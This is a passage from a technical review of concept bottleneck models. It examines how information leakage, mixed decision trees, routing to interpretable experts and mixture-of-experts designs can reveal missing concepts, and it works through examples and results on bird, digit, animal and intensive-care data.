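A split can gain information without improving accuracy. For example, a split might divide a leaf with 80 birds of species Q and 20 of R into one group of 50 Q and another of 30 Q and 20 R. This gains about 0.24 bits, but accuracy stays at 80% because Q is the majority in both groups. A user who checks only whether the sub-tree improves accuracy would miss this leaf.

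Gains also need to be weighted by the share of training samples each split divides before they are added. A leaf with 100 of 1,000 training samples and a gain of 0.30 bits contributes 0.03 bits to the leakage of the whole dataset. Further splits inside a sub-tree are weighted the same way. Ragkousis and Parbhoo describe their total as the information gain summed across all leaky splits. If that sum is unweighted, it grows with the number of leaves that have sub-trees, and twenty tiny leaves can add more to it than a large one.

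### Leakage is only part of what is missing

The gain of 0.30 bits does not measure how incomplete the concepts are for this leaf. They left 1 bit open, and the soft value of "yellow breast" happened to recover some of it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, helps to keep the two apart by writing the usual CBM assumption of a complete concept list as I(y; x | c) ≈ 0, where x is the input. Since the model computes its soft concepts from the input, they cannot contain more about the answer than the input does, and so

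I(y; ĉ | c) ≤ I(y; x | c) ≤ H(y | c)

From left to right, these are the leakage, the information in the photograph that the concepts lack, and the total uncertainty that the concepts leave. Ignoring sampling error, the photographs in the example leaf contain between 0.30 and 1 bit of information about the species that the path concepts do not record.

A soft split is thus evidence of a missing concept, but a leaf without one may lack a concept too. If the two species differed only in the colour of their feet, and the feet had no effect on the network's confidence about breast or crown, the leaf would keep its full bit of entropy and get no sub-tree. Someone who searched the merged tree only for sub-trees would miss this leaf, although it needs a new concept more than most. Ragkousis and Parbhoo acknowledge such groups and propose, as future work, searching for new concepts specifically for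 samples that "cannot take advantage of leakage". A user can already find these groups by ranking the leaves by remaining entropy and using the gain only as additional information.

A black-box model provides another check on such leaves. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, also grow a tree on hard concepts, but where the tree does badly they hand the whole leaf to a network that works from the pixels. Their simplest method grows an ordinary tree and then hands over a leaf if

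black-box errors + λ × samples in the leaf < errors of the majority answer

where λ is the price of giving up an explanation. In the example leaf the majority answer makes 50 errors. If the black box made 10 errors and λ were 0.1, the left side would be 10 + 10 = 20, and the leaf would go to the black box. On CUB, a tree with at most eight tests per path matched the accuracy of a soft CBM while answering for 57% of the birds itself.

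Schwartz and colleagues wanted to explain as many predictions as possible while keeping accuracy, and were not looking for missing concepts. The leaves they handed over to the network are still candidates for groups that lack concepts, because the network used information in those photographs that the tree had not. Some of these leaves may just need further splitting, though. The depth limit of eight yes-or-no tests allows at most 256 leaves for 200 species, so the tree may have stopped before using all the concepts that could help.

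Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees with the common view that leakage is always a defect, a view he attributes to Ragkousis and Parbhoo among others. He argues that when the concept list is incomplete, an accurate model often needs some leakage, and a model without it can't fully explain its predictions either. The second point is clearly right about the leaf with 50 Q and 50 R. Without the sub-tree, the model would give all 100 birds the same answer, and the concepts wouldn't explain why it chose Q over R. The mixed CBM is also closer to his position than the wording of its paper suggests, since by design it adds leakage in the leaves that hard concepts can't split further.

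### When the path does not stand for the whole list

The approximation H(y | c) ≈ H(s) uses only the concepts on the path, while the definition of leakage uses all the concepts. The difference does not matter if every other concept is useless in the leaf. But a concept can also be absent from the path because the minimum leaf size prevented a split on it, and such a concept could still be useful.

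Suppose again that 20 of the 100 birds in the leaf have a crest, that all 20 belong to species R, and that the minimum leaf size is 30. A hard test on "crest" would be informative, but neither tree can use it because it would create a group of only 20. If the crested birds also tend to get high soft values for "yellow breast", a threshold on those values that divides the leaf into 60 and 40 is allowed and captures some of the same information. The method would then report leakage in the leaf, even though the existing concept "crest" could have separated some of the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the term inter-concept leakage for cases like this, where the soft value of one concept carries information about another.

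Ragkousis and Parbhoo saw a leaky split disappear on intensive-care data when they lowered the minimum leaf size from 150 to 70, because a hard concept could then divide the same patients. So it is worth regrowing the tree with a smaller minimum leaf size before annotating a new concept for a leaf. If a hard test replaces the soft one, the existing concepts were already enough.

A more general remedy is to condition on the entire list. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula as Ragkousis and Parbhoo but estimates it with two classifiers. One predicts the answer from all the hard concepts, and the other from the hard and soft concepts together. Each classifier is scored on each sample by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The average score estimates H(y | c) for the first classifier and H(y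 | ĉ, c) for the second, and the first average minus the second estimates the leakage.

Calibration serves a different purpose here because the estimate depends directly on the classifiers' probabilities, so an overconfident classifier distorts it. In the tree, the entropies come from counting birds. Makonnen and colleagues therefore calibrate the probabilities of the answers rather than those of the concepts. They tested the method on synthetic data where they controlled the amount of leakage, with between 500 and 10,000 samples and five possible answers. The estimates mostly fell when the true leakage did, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

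This approach gives one number for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which groups lack concepts. Applying it to each leaf would mean training two classifiers on perhaps a hundred samples with dozens of concepts. It is more useful for checking whether the tree's weighted total is plausible.

### Greedy splitting

A standard decision tree chooses one test at a time without looking ahead, which can make sufficient concepts look insufficient. Under the earlier rule, a bird belongs to species P if it has a crest or a white throat but not both. If all four combinations are equally common, half the crested birds are P, and so are half the birds without a crest. Testing for a crest alone therefore gives no gain, and the same is true of a white throat. The tree stops with 1 bit of uncertainty, although using both tests in sequence would classify every bird correctly. If this happens at the end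 of a path and a soft value offers even a small gain, the leaf appears to lack a concept.

Schwartz and colleagues compared greedy trees with an exact search that considers combinations of tests. The exact search did clearly better on three artificial datasets with rules of this kind. On 15 others, the average scores of all their methods were within 0.6 percentage points of one another, so the problem seems uncommon in real data. This is only indirect evidence about concept lists, because the datasets were mostly ordinary tables and the models could pass difficult leaves to a black box, which hides some of a tree's mistakes. Exact search also takes a lot of computation, and it ran out of memory on two of the 20 datasets.

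With species-level annotations, this problem cannot arise, because every test sends all samples of a species to the same side. If two species in a leaf differ in any concept, testing that concept must produce a gain. Ragkousis and Parbhoo used such annotations for CUB and set the minimum leaf size to 1, so the tree keeps splitting until the species in each leaf share every recorded concept value. The path to a leaf then determines the full list of those values.

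### Gains that come from searching

A minimum leaf size of 1 creates a different problem in the sub-trees. The tree algorithm tries every threshold on every available soft concept and keeps the best. If it tries enough thresholds, one will usually partly separate the species by chance.

An example with four birds shows how strong this effect can be. Two belong to species Q and two to species R, and their soft values are random numbers unrelated to species, so the true leakage is zero. Sorting the birds by soft value gives six equally likely orders of species. In two of those, both birds of one species come first, and a threshold in the middle gives a gain of 1 bit. In the other four, the best threshold separates one bird from the other three and gives a gain of 0.31 bits. The average gain is 0.54 bits, all of it spurious. With a minimum leaf size of 2, only the middle threshold is allowed,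 and the average falls to 0.33 bits.

The bias shrinks quickly as the number of samples in a leaf grows. In a leaf of 100 birds divided evenly between two species, a threshold fixed in advance on a meaningless value produces an average gain of less than 0.01 bits. Searching for the best threshold makes this gain a few times larger, but still far below the 0.30 bits in the example. Ragkousis and Parbhoo required at least 150 samples per leaf for the digits and 30 for the intensive-care patients, but their minimum of 1 for the birds does not limit the bias. Almost no two photographs get exactly the same soft value, so unless some other rule stops it, a sub-tree can keep splitting until each leaf contains training birds of only one species.

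Using a threshold also makes the gain an underestimate, because replacing a graded value with a yes or no discards information. The two errors do not reliably cancel. The gain from one split is probably somewhat too low in a large leaf and probably too high in a small one.

Another difficulty is that the sub-trees learn from the same photographs as the concept predictor. Networks tend to be more confident about photographs they were trained on, so a threshold that fits the training values may be wrong for new photographs.

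The information gain of a split can never be negative on the samples used to choose it, so chance always looks like leakage. By contrast, the estimates of Makonnen and colleagues sometimes fell below zero in their smallest settings. True leakage cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign that the estimate is mostly noise. To check for noise in a tree, an analyst can choose the threshold on half of the birds in a leaf and test whether it still separates the species in the other half. If the leaf is too small to divide, the analyst can shuffle the species labels many times and repeat the search each time to see how large a gain chance alone would produce.

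## What did the tree method find, and how far can it be trusted?

Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested the mixed CBM in 2024 on handwritten digits, birds and intensive-care patients. In each test, the sequential version was more accurate than the hard tree it grew from, by at most 2.4 percentage points, while the joint version gained up to 36 points on the digits. The results for individual leaves matter more for finding missing concepts, and they show that the method missed some groups and gave at least one false alarm.

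### The three tests

The digits came from Morpho-MNIST, which describes each digit by its thickness, area, length, width, height and slant. Ragkousis and Parbhoo divided each measurement into small, medium and large ranges and treated each range as a concept. Such a list is bound to be incomplete, since a six turned upside down looks like a nine of the same thickness and length.

For the birds, they kept 45 of the 112 CUB concepts. These cover bill shape, breast pattern and the colours of the wings, back, breast, upperparts and upper tail. No two species share the same values for all 112 concepts, so two species that match on the remaining 45 must differ in at least one of the 67 removed.

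The patients came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and the task was to predict who would survive. Ragkousis and Parbhoo selected adults aged up to 90 who had spent at most 48 hours in intensive care. The database has no concept annotations, so they calculated organ-failure scores for six body systems, such as the kidneys and the cardiovascular system. They called scores of 0 and 1 normal, 2 and 3 moderate, and 4 severe. Three levels for each of six systems gave them 18 concepts.

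The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Entropy-Net (Barbiero et al., 2022) is a neural network that can replace the tree as label predictor and produces logical rules as explanations.

| Model | Digits | Birds | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tree | 47.20 | 46.51 | 81.65 |
| Mixed tree, sequential | 49.62 | 47.39 | 82.05 |
| Soft tree, sequential | 48.42 | 55.59 | 83.05 |
| Mixed tree, joint (λ = 0.1) | 83.16 | 56.55 | 82.55 |
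| Entropy-Net on hard concepts | 46.31 | 56.07 | 82.65 |
| Entropy-Net on soft concepts, sequential | 52.26 | 65.23 | 83.34 |
| Black box | 99.99 | 84.35 | 92.74 |

The gap between the hard tree and the black box is 53 points for the digits, 38 for the birds and 11 for the patients. The sequential mixed tree closed less than 5% of each gap, so its sub-trees recovered almost none of the information that the black box used and the hard tree lacked.

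Ragkousis and Parbhoo report each accuracy without a margin of error. This omission matters most for the patient data, where accuracies differ in steps of about 0.1 points, which suggests a test set of roughly 1,000 people. The gain of 0.40 points would then mean about four more correct predictions. Even if the sub-trees corrected four predictions and introduced no errors, the evidence would be no stronger than a coin landing heads four times in a row, which happens one time in sixteen.

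The joint version did far better on the digits, but its concept values were less accurate. With λ at 0.1, it classified 83.16% of the digits correctly and got 83.38% of the concept values right, compared with 89.94% for the sequential version. With λ at 100, its concept accuracy rose to 90.58%, but its digit accuracy fell to 50.72%, only slightly above the sequential version's. On the birds, changing λ hardly affected either accuracy.

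Ragkousis and Parbhoo also conclude that mixed trees leak less than soft ones. The design does confine soft values to the sub-trees, but the results they cite for this conclusion are accuracies. They give no leakage figure for the soft trees, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

### How much of the shortfall is the tree's own?

On the bird data, Entropy-Net and the hard tree received the same rounded concept values, but Entropy-Net's accuracy was 9.6 points higher. Missing concepts therefore cannot explain this part of the tree's shortfall, which is about ten times the gain from the leaky sub-trees. On the patient data, Entropy-Net with hard concepts beat the sequential mixed tree by only 0.6 points, and on the digits it did slightly worse than the hard tree.

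A likely reason is that a tree cannot recover from a wrong concept value. It needs about eight yes-or-no tests to tell 200 species apart, and the bird network got 94.8% of concept values right. If its errors were independent and equally common for all concepts, only about 65% of the birds would pass eight tests without a mistake. The others would end up in the wrong leaf, where a sub-tree is of little use. A network that weighs all 45 concepts together can make up for one wrong value with several right ones.

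*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) offers a measure of leakage that does not depend on the limits of one tree:

leakage = accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts

with negative results counted as zero. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy for the 45 bird concepts, but Entropy-Net's 56.07% from rounded predictions suggests that it is at least that high. The soft tree's 55.59% would then be no evidence of leakage at all, although it is nine points above the hard tree. The measure has its own blind spot, since a leaky model with many concept errors can stay below the limit. It also gives only one figure for the whole dataset.

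### Explanations that match the model

Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared the explanations from the trees with those from Entropy-Net. They measured fidelity, here the share of samples on which the extracted rules agree with the model, and *explanation accuracy*, which is how well the rules perform when they replace the model.

| | Digits | Birds | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-Net, fidelity | 77.81 | 46.87 | 56.11 |
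| Entropy-Net, explanation accuracy | 25.01 | 42.37 | 68.94 |
| Mixed tree, fidelity | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed tree, explanation accuracy | 49.62 | 47.39 | 82.05 |

Entropy-Net extracts a separate rule for each class. When the list lacks a concept, one sample can satisfy the rules of several classes, so the rules don't determine an answer. Fidelity was almost perfect in earlier tests by Barbiero and colleagues, so the low values here suggest that rule extraction can be unreliable when the concepts are incomplete.

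Any decision tree scores 100% on fidelity, because its rules are the model. The ordinary soft tree therefore matches the mixed tree on fidelity, and its explanation accuracy is higher on the birds (55.59%) and the patients (83.05%). Trees do better than Entropy-Net on these measures, but that is no reason to prefer a mixed tree to an ordinary one. The explanation accuracies may also not be strictly comparable, because Barbiero and colleagues measured theirs as an average F1 score over the classes, while the trees' figures equal their ordinary accuracy to two decimal places.

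### Fifteen groups of digits

To examine individual leaves, Ragkousis and Parbhoo reduced the digit task to sixes, eights and nines, and the concepts to length, thickness and width. The hard tree had 15 leaves, of which the sequential version extended three and the joint version extended six. The table shows the accuracy in every leaf that either version extended, with the information gain of each leaky split in brackets.

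| Path | Hard tree | Sequential mixed tree | Joint mixed tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.82% | 45.76% (0.054 and 0.006 bits) | 60.45% (0.191 and 0.191 bits) |
| 7 | 37.39% | 41.73% (0.111 bits) | no split |
| 9 | 52.57% | no split | 90.72% (0.795 bits) |
| 10 | 58.29% | no split | 91.49% (0.715 bits) |
| 13 | 39.18% | no split | 81.98% (0.931 bits) |
| 14 | 44.91% | 57.70% (0.230 bits) | 80.65% (0.968 bits) |
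| 15 | 55.14% | no split | 84.19% (0.911 bits) |

The largest sequential gain is on path 14, where a split on the soft value of "large length" raises accuracy by almost 13 points. Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that this concept could benefit from additional information. It may simply be too coarse. They divide a continuous measurement into three ranges, and a network's predictions are usually less confident for digits near the edge of a range than for those in the middle. The soft value may therefore roughly indicate a digit's length. If so, recording length on a finer scale would fix the leaf without any new concept.

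Path 13 is the clearest case of a missed group. The hard tree's accuracy there is 39.18%, while random guessing among the three possible digits would be right a third of the time. The sequential version finds nothing to split, so someone using leakage to detect missing concepts would overlook this leaf. But joint training raises accuracy on this leaf to 81.98%, so the images do contain information that separates these digits.

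The hard tree does well in only two of the 15 leaves, path 11 (99.29%) and path 12 (92.00%). In the other 13, including path 13, its accuracy is between 37% and 71%. The sequential version extends only three of those 13 leaves. Some of the errors in the remaining ten may come from wrong concept values, but four of the ten improve by 29 points or more under joint training.

The joint version is not a complete search either. It finds no split on path 7, where the sequential version does, and neither version extends paths 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, even though path 6 has an accuracy of only 44.20%. Ranking the leaves by accuracy would have located groups better here, since the five worst leaves include all three that the sequential version extended, plus paths 6 and 13. The leaky split does add a clue about which concept to examine in a leaf.

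The published results for these paths contain an error. For path 11, Ragkousis and Parbhoo list an accuracy of 99.29% for the hard tree and 52.57% for the sequential mixed tree, but no leaky split. Without a leaky split, the leaf gives the same answers in both trees, so its accuracy can't change. The correct entry is presumably 99.29%, since 52.57% also appears on path 9, which suggests a copying mistake. They also call the patient data MIMIC-IV in the text but MIMIC-III in the results tables.

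A model can also have low leakage because it ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four concept-based architectures by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. ECBM scored 0.0017, while the other three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, because ECBM predicted the answer from the image instead of from the concepts. These figures come from a single training run, but the explanation does not depend on their exact size. The sub-trees of a mixed CBM cannot fail this way, since they use only concept values. If another model has a low leakage score, it is still necessary to check that its answers depend on its concepts.

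### Two woodpeckers

In the paper's most intuitive example, the hard tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers with the 45 concepts. A sub-tree could, by testing whether the calibrated probability of "solid breast pattern" was above 70%. The probability was below 70% for the red-bellied woodpeckers and above it for the vast majority of the red-headed ones.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo then looked at many photographs of both species and proposed a reason. The red-headed woodpecker's breast is entirely white, so its pattern is plainly solid, while the red-bellied woodpecker's breast often shows orange dots. They present this as a visually plausible intuition. Someone choosing new concepts could test it by labelling orange dots on the breast and regrowing the tree to see whether the leaky split disappears, but Ragkousis and Parbhoo did not report such a test.

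There are at least two other ways to read the split. First, the species-level label may be wrong for some photographs. If CUB lists the red-bellied woodpecker as having a solid breast but a photograph shows dots, the network's uncertainty is justified and the annotation needs correcting. Second, the network may have responded to the dots even though a different feature would be a better concept. One of the 67 removed concepts must separate the two species. The name "red-headed" suggests head colour, which is not among the seven kinds of concept that remained. So the sub-tree found a pair of species that did lack a concept, but the concept it split on may be unrelated to the missing one.

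This experiment could have tested the method much more strongly than one example does, because the gap was artificial and an analyst can list exactly which species share all 45 values. Comparing that list with the leaves that got a useful sub-tree would show how many of the known gaps the method finds. Ragkousis and Parbhoo illustrate several more pairs of species that the sub-trees separated, but they do not give this count.

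### Leaks that depend on the size of a leaf

The patient data include the most direct evidence of a false alarm. Ragkousis and Parbhoo grew the tree four times with different minimum leaf sizes:

| Minimum patients per leaf | Leaky splits | What the tree does |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | One | Among patients with moderate kidney failure, it predicts survival with more confidence if the probability of "moderate" is above 80% |
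| 70 | None | It divides the same patients by the condition of their heart and circulation |
| 50 | None | It fits the data better, still with hard concepts only |
| 30 | Two | Among other things, it treats patients as more likely to live if the probability of "severe kidney failure" is above 90% |

The rule at 150 makes medical sense, because a patient whose kidneys are clearly in moderate condition is probably not close to severe failure. The list already contained a concept that divided these patients, and only the limit on leaf size kept the tree from using it. A user who didn't know this could reasonably conclude that the patients need another concept.

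With a minimum group size of 30, the leaky rule implies that patients with clearer signs of severe kidney failure are more likely to survive. Ragkousis and Parbhoo regard such a counterintuitive rule as a sign of noise in the concept annotations. That is doubtful here, because they calculated the concepts from measurements instead of having people annotate them, and the network predicted them with 98.67% accuracy. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation. If one in six patients dies on average, a group of 30 will usually have between two and eight deaths, and a tree that tries many thresholds has a good chance of finding one where the patients with clearer signs of kidney failure happened to survive more often.

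But they list 30 as the setting for their experiments on patients, so the improvement from 81.65% to 82.05% seems to come from the tree whose leaky rules they found unconvincing.

The digits behave differently because there are many more of them. For the full task, with a minimum of 150 digits per leaf, the sequential mixed tree had 147 nodes (tests and leaves together) and an accuracy of 49.6%. With a minimum of 20, it had 795 nodes and reached 55.1%. This 5.5-point increase is more than twice the gain from leakage at 150, so the larger minimum was preventing many useful splits. Ragkousis and Parbhoo give no figures for the hard tree at the smaller minimums, so it is unclear how many of these splits used hard concepts. With a minimum of 5, the tree tripled to 2,455 nodes, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the new tests must have fitted peculiarities of the training digits, and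 no user could read a tree that large.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo present the minimum leaf size as the only setting of their label predictor and advise tuning it carefully. For finding missing concepts, trying several sizes is safer than choosing one. A leaf that gets a leaky split at minimum sizes of 150, 70 and 50 is a better candidate for new annotations than one that gets it at only one of them.

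In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2022) study the same problem in regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class. They point out that ordinary significance tests no longer control the rate of false alarms when the same data are used to choose the splits and to test them, and they develop tests that account for how the splits were chosen. Their method does not apply directly to a tree that predicts species or survival, but reusing the data causes the same problem there.

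*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses trees for a task closer to this one, finding groups of patients for whom a clinical risk model is badly calibrated. It warns that results from small leaves can be unstable and hard to reproduce. It recommends sending new patients down the finished tree to check whether each leaf's error is about what the tree predicted, then repeating the analysis while excluding more and more of the smallest leaves. Both checks would suit a mixed CBM, and they would be essential with a minimum leaf size of 1, as in the bird experiment.

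A leaky split can survive such checks even when no concept is missing. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) traces the advantage of soft concepts to two problems, an insufficient concept list and a concept predictor that is not expressive enough, for instance because it predicts each concept separately and ignores how they occur together. If the predictor is the problem, a better one may remove the split without any change to the list. Ragkousis and Parbhoo propose trying more expressive predictors in the mixed CBM but have not published results.

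### Later work

All the evidence for the mixed CBM still comes from the October 2024 preprint. The code is public, but searches up to early December 2026 found no peer-reviewed version, independent replication or later study that applied the method.

Espinosa Zarlenga lists the tree method among methods for mitigating leakage, and Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, name it as a way to control leakage. Both treat it as a way to limit what soft concepts pass on, rather than to find missing concepts.

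## Can routing samples to different models separate those the concepts explain?

The mixed CBM grows one tree for all samples and then identifies leaves where the concepts are insufficient. A model can also learn to divide the samples by sending each one either to a small model that predicts from concepts or to a network that does not. The samples not sent to any concept model might be the ones the concepts do not explain. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) developed a method that does this, called Route, Interpret, Repeat, in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*.

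### Carving rules out of a black box

The method starts from a finished black-box model. Ghosh and colleagues freeze its image-processing layers and fit a function that reads concept values from them, dropping any concept that this function predicts with an accuracy or AUC below 70%. They then repeat three steps:

1. *Route.* A small neural network, the *selector*, reads a sample's concept values and returns the probability of sending the sample to an interpretable model.
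2. *Interpret.* The interpretable model, called an *expert*, predicts the answer from the same concept values. The experts here are Entropy-Nets, so each one produces logical rules. An expert learns to reproduce the black box's output on the samples it receives.
3. *Repeat.* The *residual* is the difference between the black box's output and the expert's. Ghosh and colleagues retrain the last layers of the black box to approximate this difference on the samples that the expert did not take. The result serves as the black box for the next round.

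The rounds stop when the experts cover at least 90% of the samples, or when the residual's accuracy falls below 70%, because a model that performs so badly is not worth explaining. A new photograph goes to the first expert whose selector returns at least 0.5. If no selector does, the final residual makes the prediction without an explanation.

This produced six experts on the bird photographs, and different experts can have different rules for the same species. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rule includes a solid belly pattern, another's a multicoloured back, and a third's grey legs. However, if Ghosh and colleagues used the usual species-level labels for CUB, all bay-breasted warblers have identical true concept values, so a selector could not use those values to separate them. It would have to use differences in the predicted values, which come from prediction errors or from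 leakage.

### The objective and the coverage target

*Coverage* is the share of samples that a selector sends to its expert. In round k, Ghosh and colleagues train the selector π and the expert g together to minimise the *selective risk*:

selective risk = [ (1/m) × Σ Lⱼ ] / ζ, subject to ζ ≥ τ

Here m is the number of training samples, ζ is the average of the selector's probabilities over all m of them, and τ is the coverage target, which the developer sets. The loss for sample j is

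Lⱼ = ℓ(black box's output, expert's output) × π(cⱼ) × Π (1 − πᵢ(cⱼ))

The first factor, ℓ, measures how far the expert is from the black box, with a small extra term for the true label. The second is the probability that the current selector accepts the sample. The last, a product over all earlier rounds, is the probability that no earlier selector accepted it. A sample therefore adds to an expert's loss only if it reaches that expert.

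Dividing by ζ turns the total into a loss per accepted sample, so the selector can't bring the loss to zero by accepting nothing. It could still accept only a handful of very easy samples, but requiring ζ to reach the target τ prevents that. In practice, Ghosh and colleagues replace this constraint with a penalty proportional to max(0, τ − ζ)², which applies only when ζ is below τ. Half of the training loss comes from an ordinary loss over all samples, which keeps the expert from specialising on the wrong ones before it has learned anything useful.

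In the earlier dataset of 200 samples (100 of P with c = 1, and 50 each of Q and R with c = 0), the result depends heavily on τ. Suppose the black box is always right and ℓ counts errors. With τ at 0.5, the selector can accept exactly the samples with c = 1. The selective risk is then zero, and the left-over group is the one that lacks a concept, which is the ideal result.

With τ at 0.75, the selector has to accept more samples, but its only input is c, so it cannot distinguish Q from R. The solution with the lowest loss gives all 100 samples with c = 0 a probability of 0.5. The expert then makes 25 expected errors on 150 expected samples, a selective risk of about 0.17. When the model is used, a probability of 0.5 counts as acceptance, so all 100 samples go to the expert. No samples are left over, although the concepts still explain only half of the data.

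For the birds, Ghosh and colleagues set τ to 0.2 for each of the six experts. These targets add up to 120%, which is possible because the formula for ζ also counts samples that earlier experts have taken. Under the formula as written, a later selector could even meet its target by accepting those samples, since they add almost nothing to its loss. So the size of the leftover group depends on the targets and the stopping rule as well as the concepts.

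### Results of the experts

Ghosh and colleagues tried the method with two kinds of black box for the birds and other animals, a ResNet (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used other convolutional networks for the medical tasks. The table gives accuracies for birds and other animals, and AUC for the two medical tasks.

| Data and black box | Black box | Experts on the samples they cover | Coverage | Experts plus residual |
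|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| AwA2, vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 |
| AwA2, ResNet | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Skin lesions | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

On CUB with the vision transformer, several experts did clearly better than a sequentially trained CBM, which has one label predictor and reached 0.86. The experts also had a higher completeness score. Using only the ten concepts with the largest weights, they scored 0.9, while a single Entropy-Net fitted to the same black box scored 0.75. Setting the ten leading concepts to zero lowered the experts' accuracy by 53% and the single network's by 42%.

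The experts rank the concepts separately and may use many more than ten between them, so the comparison is not quite ten concepts against ten. It is good evidence that different photographs need different concepts, but weaker evidence that a short list is enough. Some of the rules are also long. With the ResNet, the sixth bird expert used 105 of the 108 concepts, so a photograph can count as explained even if few people would read a rule that long.

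The experts can also be wrong on the samples they cover. On CUB with the vision transformer, they covered 95% of samples and got 9% of those wrong, which accounts for about 8.6 percentage points of the 10% total error. Roughly 85% of all wrong answers therefore came with a logical rule, and the rest fell in the left-over group.

An expert can also explain an error perfectly, since its task is to imitate the black box. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with pictures in which most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land. The black box was right about 96% of the waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. When it mistook a waterbird in a forest for a landbird, the expert's rule contained the concept "forest". This explanation was faithful, and it was useful because it exposed the black box's reliance on backgrounds. But the sample was covered, so someone who looked only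 at the left-over group would have missed the error.

### What the left-over group contains

Ghosh and colleagues call the left-over samples the "hardest" and found that the original black box also classified them badly. This weakens the case that concepts are missing. If a model with access to the whole image also fails, the photograph may be blurred or wrongly labelled, or the species may be hard to recognise from any angle. A new concept would help only if it added information that the black box had failed to use.

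The AwA2 results with the vision transformer don't fit this account, assuming that all the figures in the table refer to the same test photographs. The experts cover 94% of the photographs and get 97% of those right. Since overall accuracy is 94%, the residual must get only about 47% of the remaining photographs right. The original black box errs on 1% of all photographs, so even if all its errors fell within the remaining 6%, it would get five sixths of that group right. Rounding can narrow this gap but not close it. The original black box was therefore much better on these photographs than the residual that replaced it, so part of their difficulty comes from the method.

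These photographs do not necessarily lack a concept. In AwA2, the true concept values determine the class of every photograph, unless the 70% threshold removed concepts needed to identify some animals. The photographs were more likely left over because their concept values were predicted wrongly or because the selectors stopped accepting samples once the experts had covered 90%. AwA2 therefore has no known gap in its concepts against which to check the left-over group, and neither does CUB if its concept labels are species-level.

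Two of the earlier tests can help explain such a group if the annotations describe individual photographs. If a flexible model trained on the annotated concept values fails where the original black box succeeds, a concept is probably missing. If both fail, the left-over group alone is not enough to tell whether a concept is missing or the labels are noisy.

The left-over group is still useful because it explicitly identifies the samples for which the model has no explanation. Methods whose residual corrects every sample do not identify such a group. Ghosh and colleagues also use the order of the experts to choose which samples a person should correct first.

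### Another rule or another concept?

A single expert can fail on a group for two reasons that need different remedies. One is that the group needs a different rule over the same concepts. In the earlier example, species P has a crest or a white throat but not both. One linear rule is not enough to identify P, but two are. Among crested birds, those without a white throat are P, and among the rest, those with a white throat are P. The crest determines which rule applies, so nobody has to annotate anything new.

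The other reason is that no rule over the concepts can determine the answer, as with Q and R in the 200-sample dataset. If the selector and the experts take only the concepts' true values as input, together they are just a more complicated function of those values, so adding experts cannot reduce H(y | c).

This changes if the selector takes the image as input. One expert can then have the rule "c absent means Q" and another "c absent means R", and the selector uses the image to pick between them. Every answer is now correct. The user sees a simple rule over a named concept, but the selector distinguished Q from R, and its choice has no explanation.

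How much a selector m can contribute depends on the number of experts M:

I(y; m | c) ≤ log₂ M

With two experts, the choice can carry up to 1 bit, exactly what the group with c = 0 was missing.

### Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, use a selector of this second kind. A concept predictor estimates the concepts from the image, a selector estimates from the same image which of M experts should answer, and the chosen expert computes the answer from the concepts:

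p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) × Σₘ p(m | x) × p(y | c, expert m)

The developer chooses M and the form of the experts. In the linear version, each expert is a weighted sum of concepts. In the symbolic version, a search program looks for a short formula built from operations the user allows, such as addition and multiplication. To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues train the experts on annotated concept values and round yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1. The number of rules is finite, so a user can read all of them before using the model.

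The experiments used nine datasets, including AwA2 and CUB with full and deliberately shortened concept lists. The short AwA2 list has nine concepts: black, grey, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. An "unconstrained" rule is a small neural network that can combine the concepts in any way.

| Concept list | One linear rule | One unconstrained rule | Two linear rules | Two unconstrained rules | Black box |
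|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 74.2 | 74.5 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 68.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 75.5 | 81.7 |
| CUB, shortened list | 54.6 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 81.3 |

The second row separates the two remedies unusually well. Replacing the linear rule with an unconstrained one raises accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the problem is that the nine concepts cannot distinguish some of the 50 animals, not the form of the rule. Yet adding a second linear rule raises accuracy by 23 points, almost to the level of the black box. The experts still receive the same nine concepts, so nearly all of this gain must come from the selector's access to the image.

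Accuracy stays at 97.3% with three, four or five linear rules. Each rule gives only one answer for a given combination of concept values, so this plateau suggests that most of the ambiguous combinations were each shared by only two animals. The selector had to make a single yes-or-no distinction for each of these pairs. A well-chosen tenth concept could make the same distinction, although different pairs might need different concepts.

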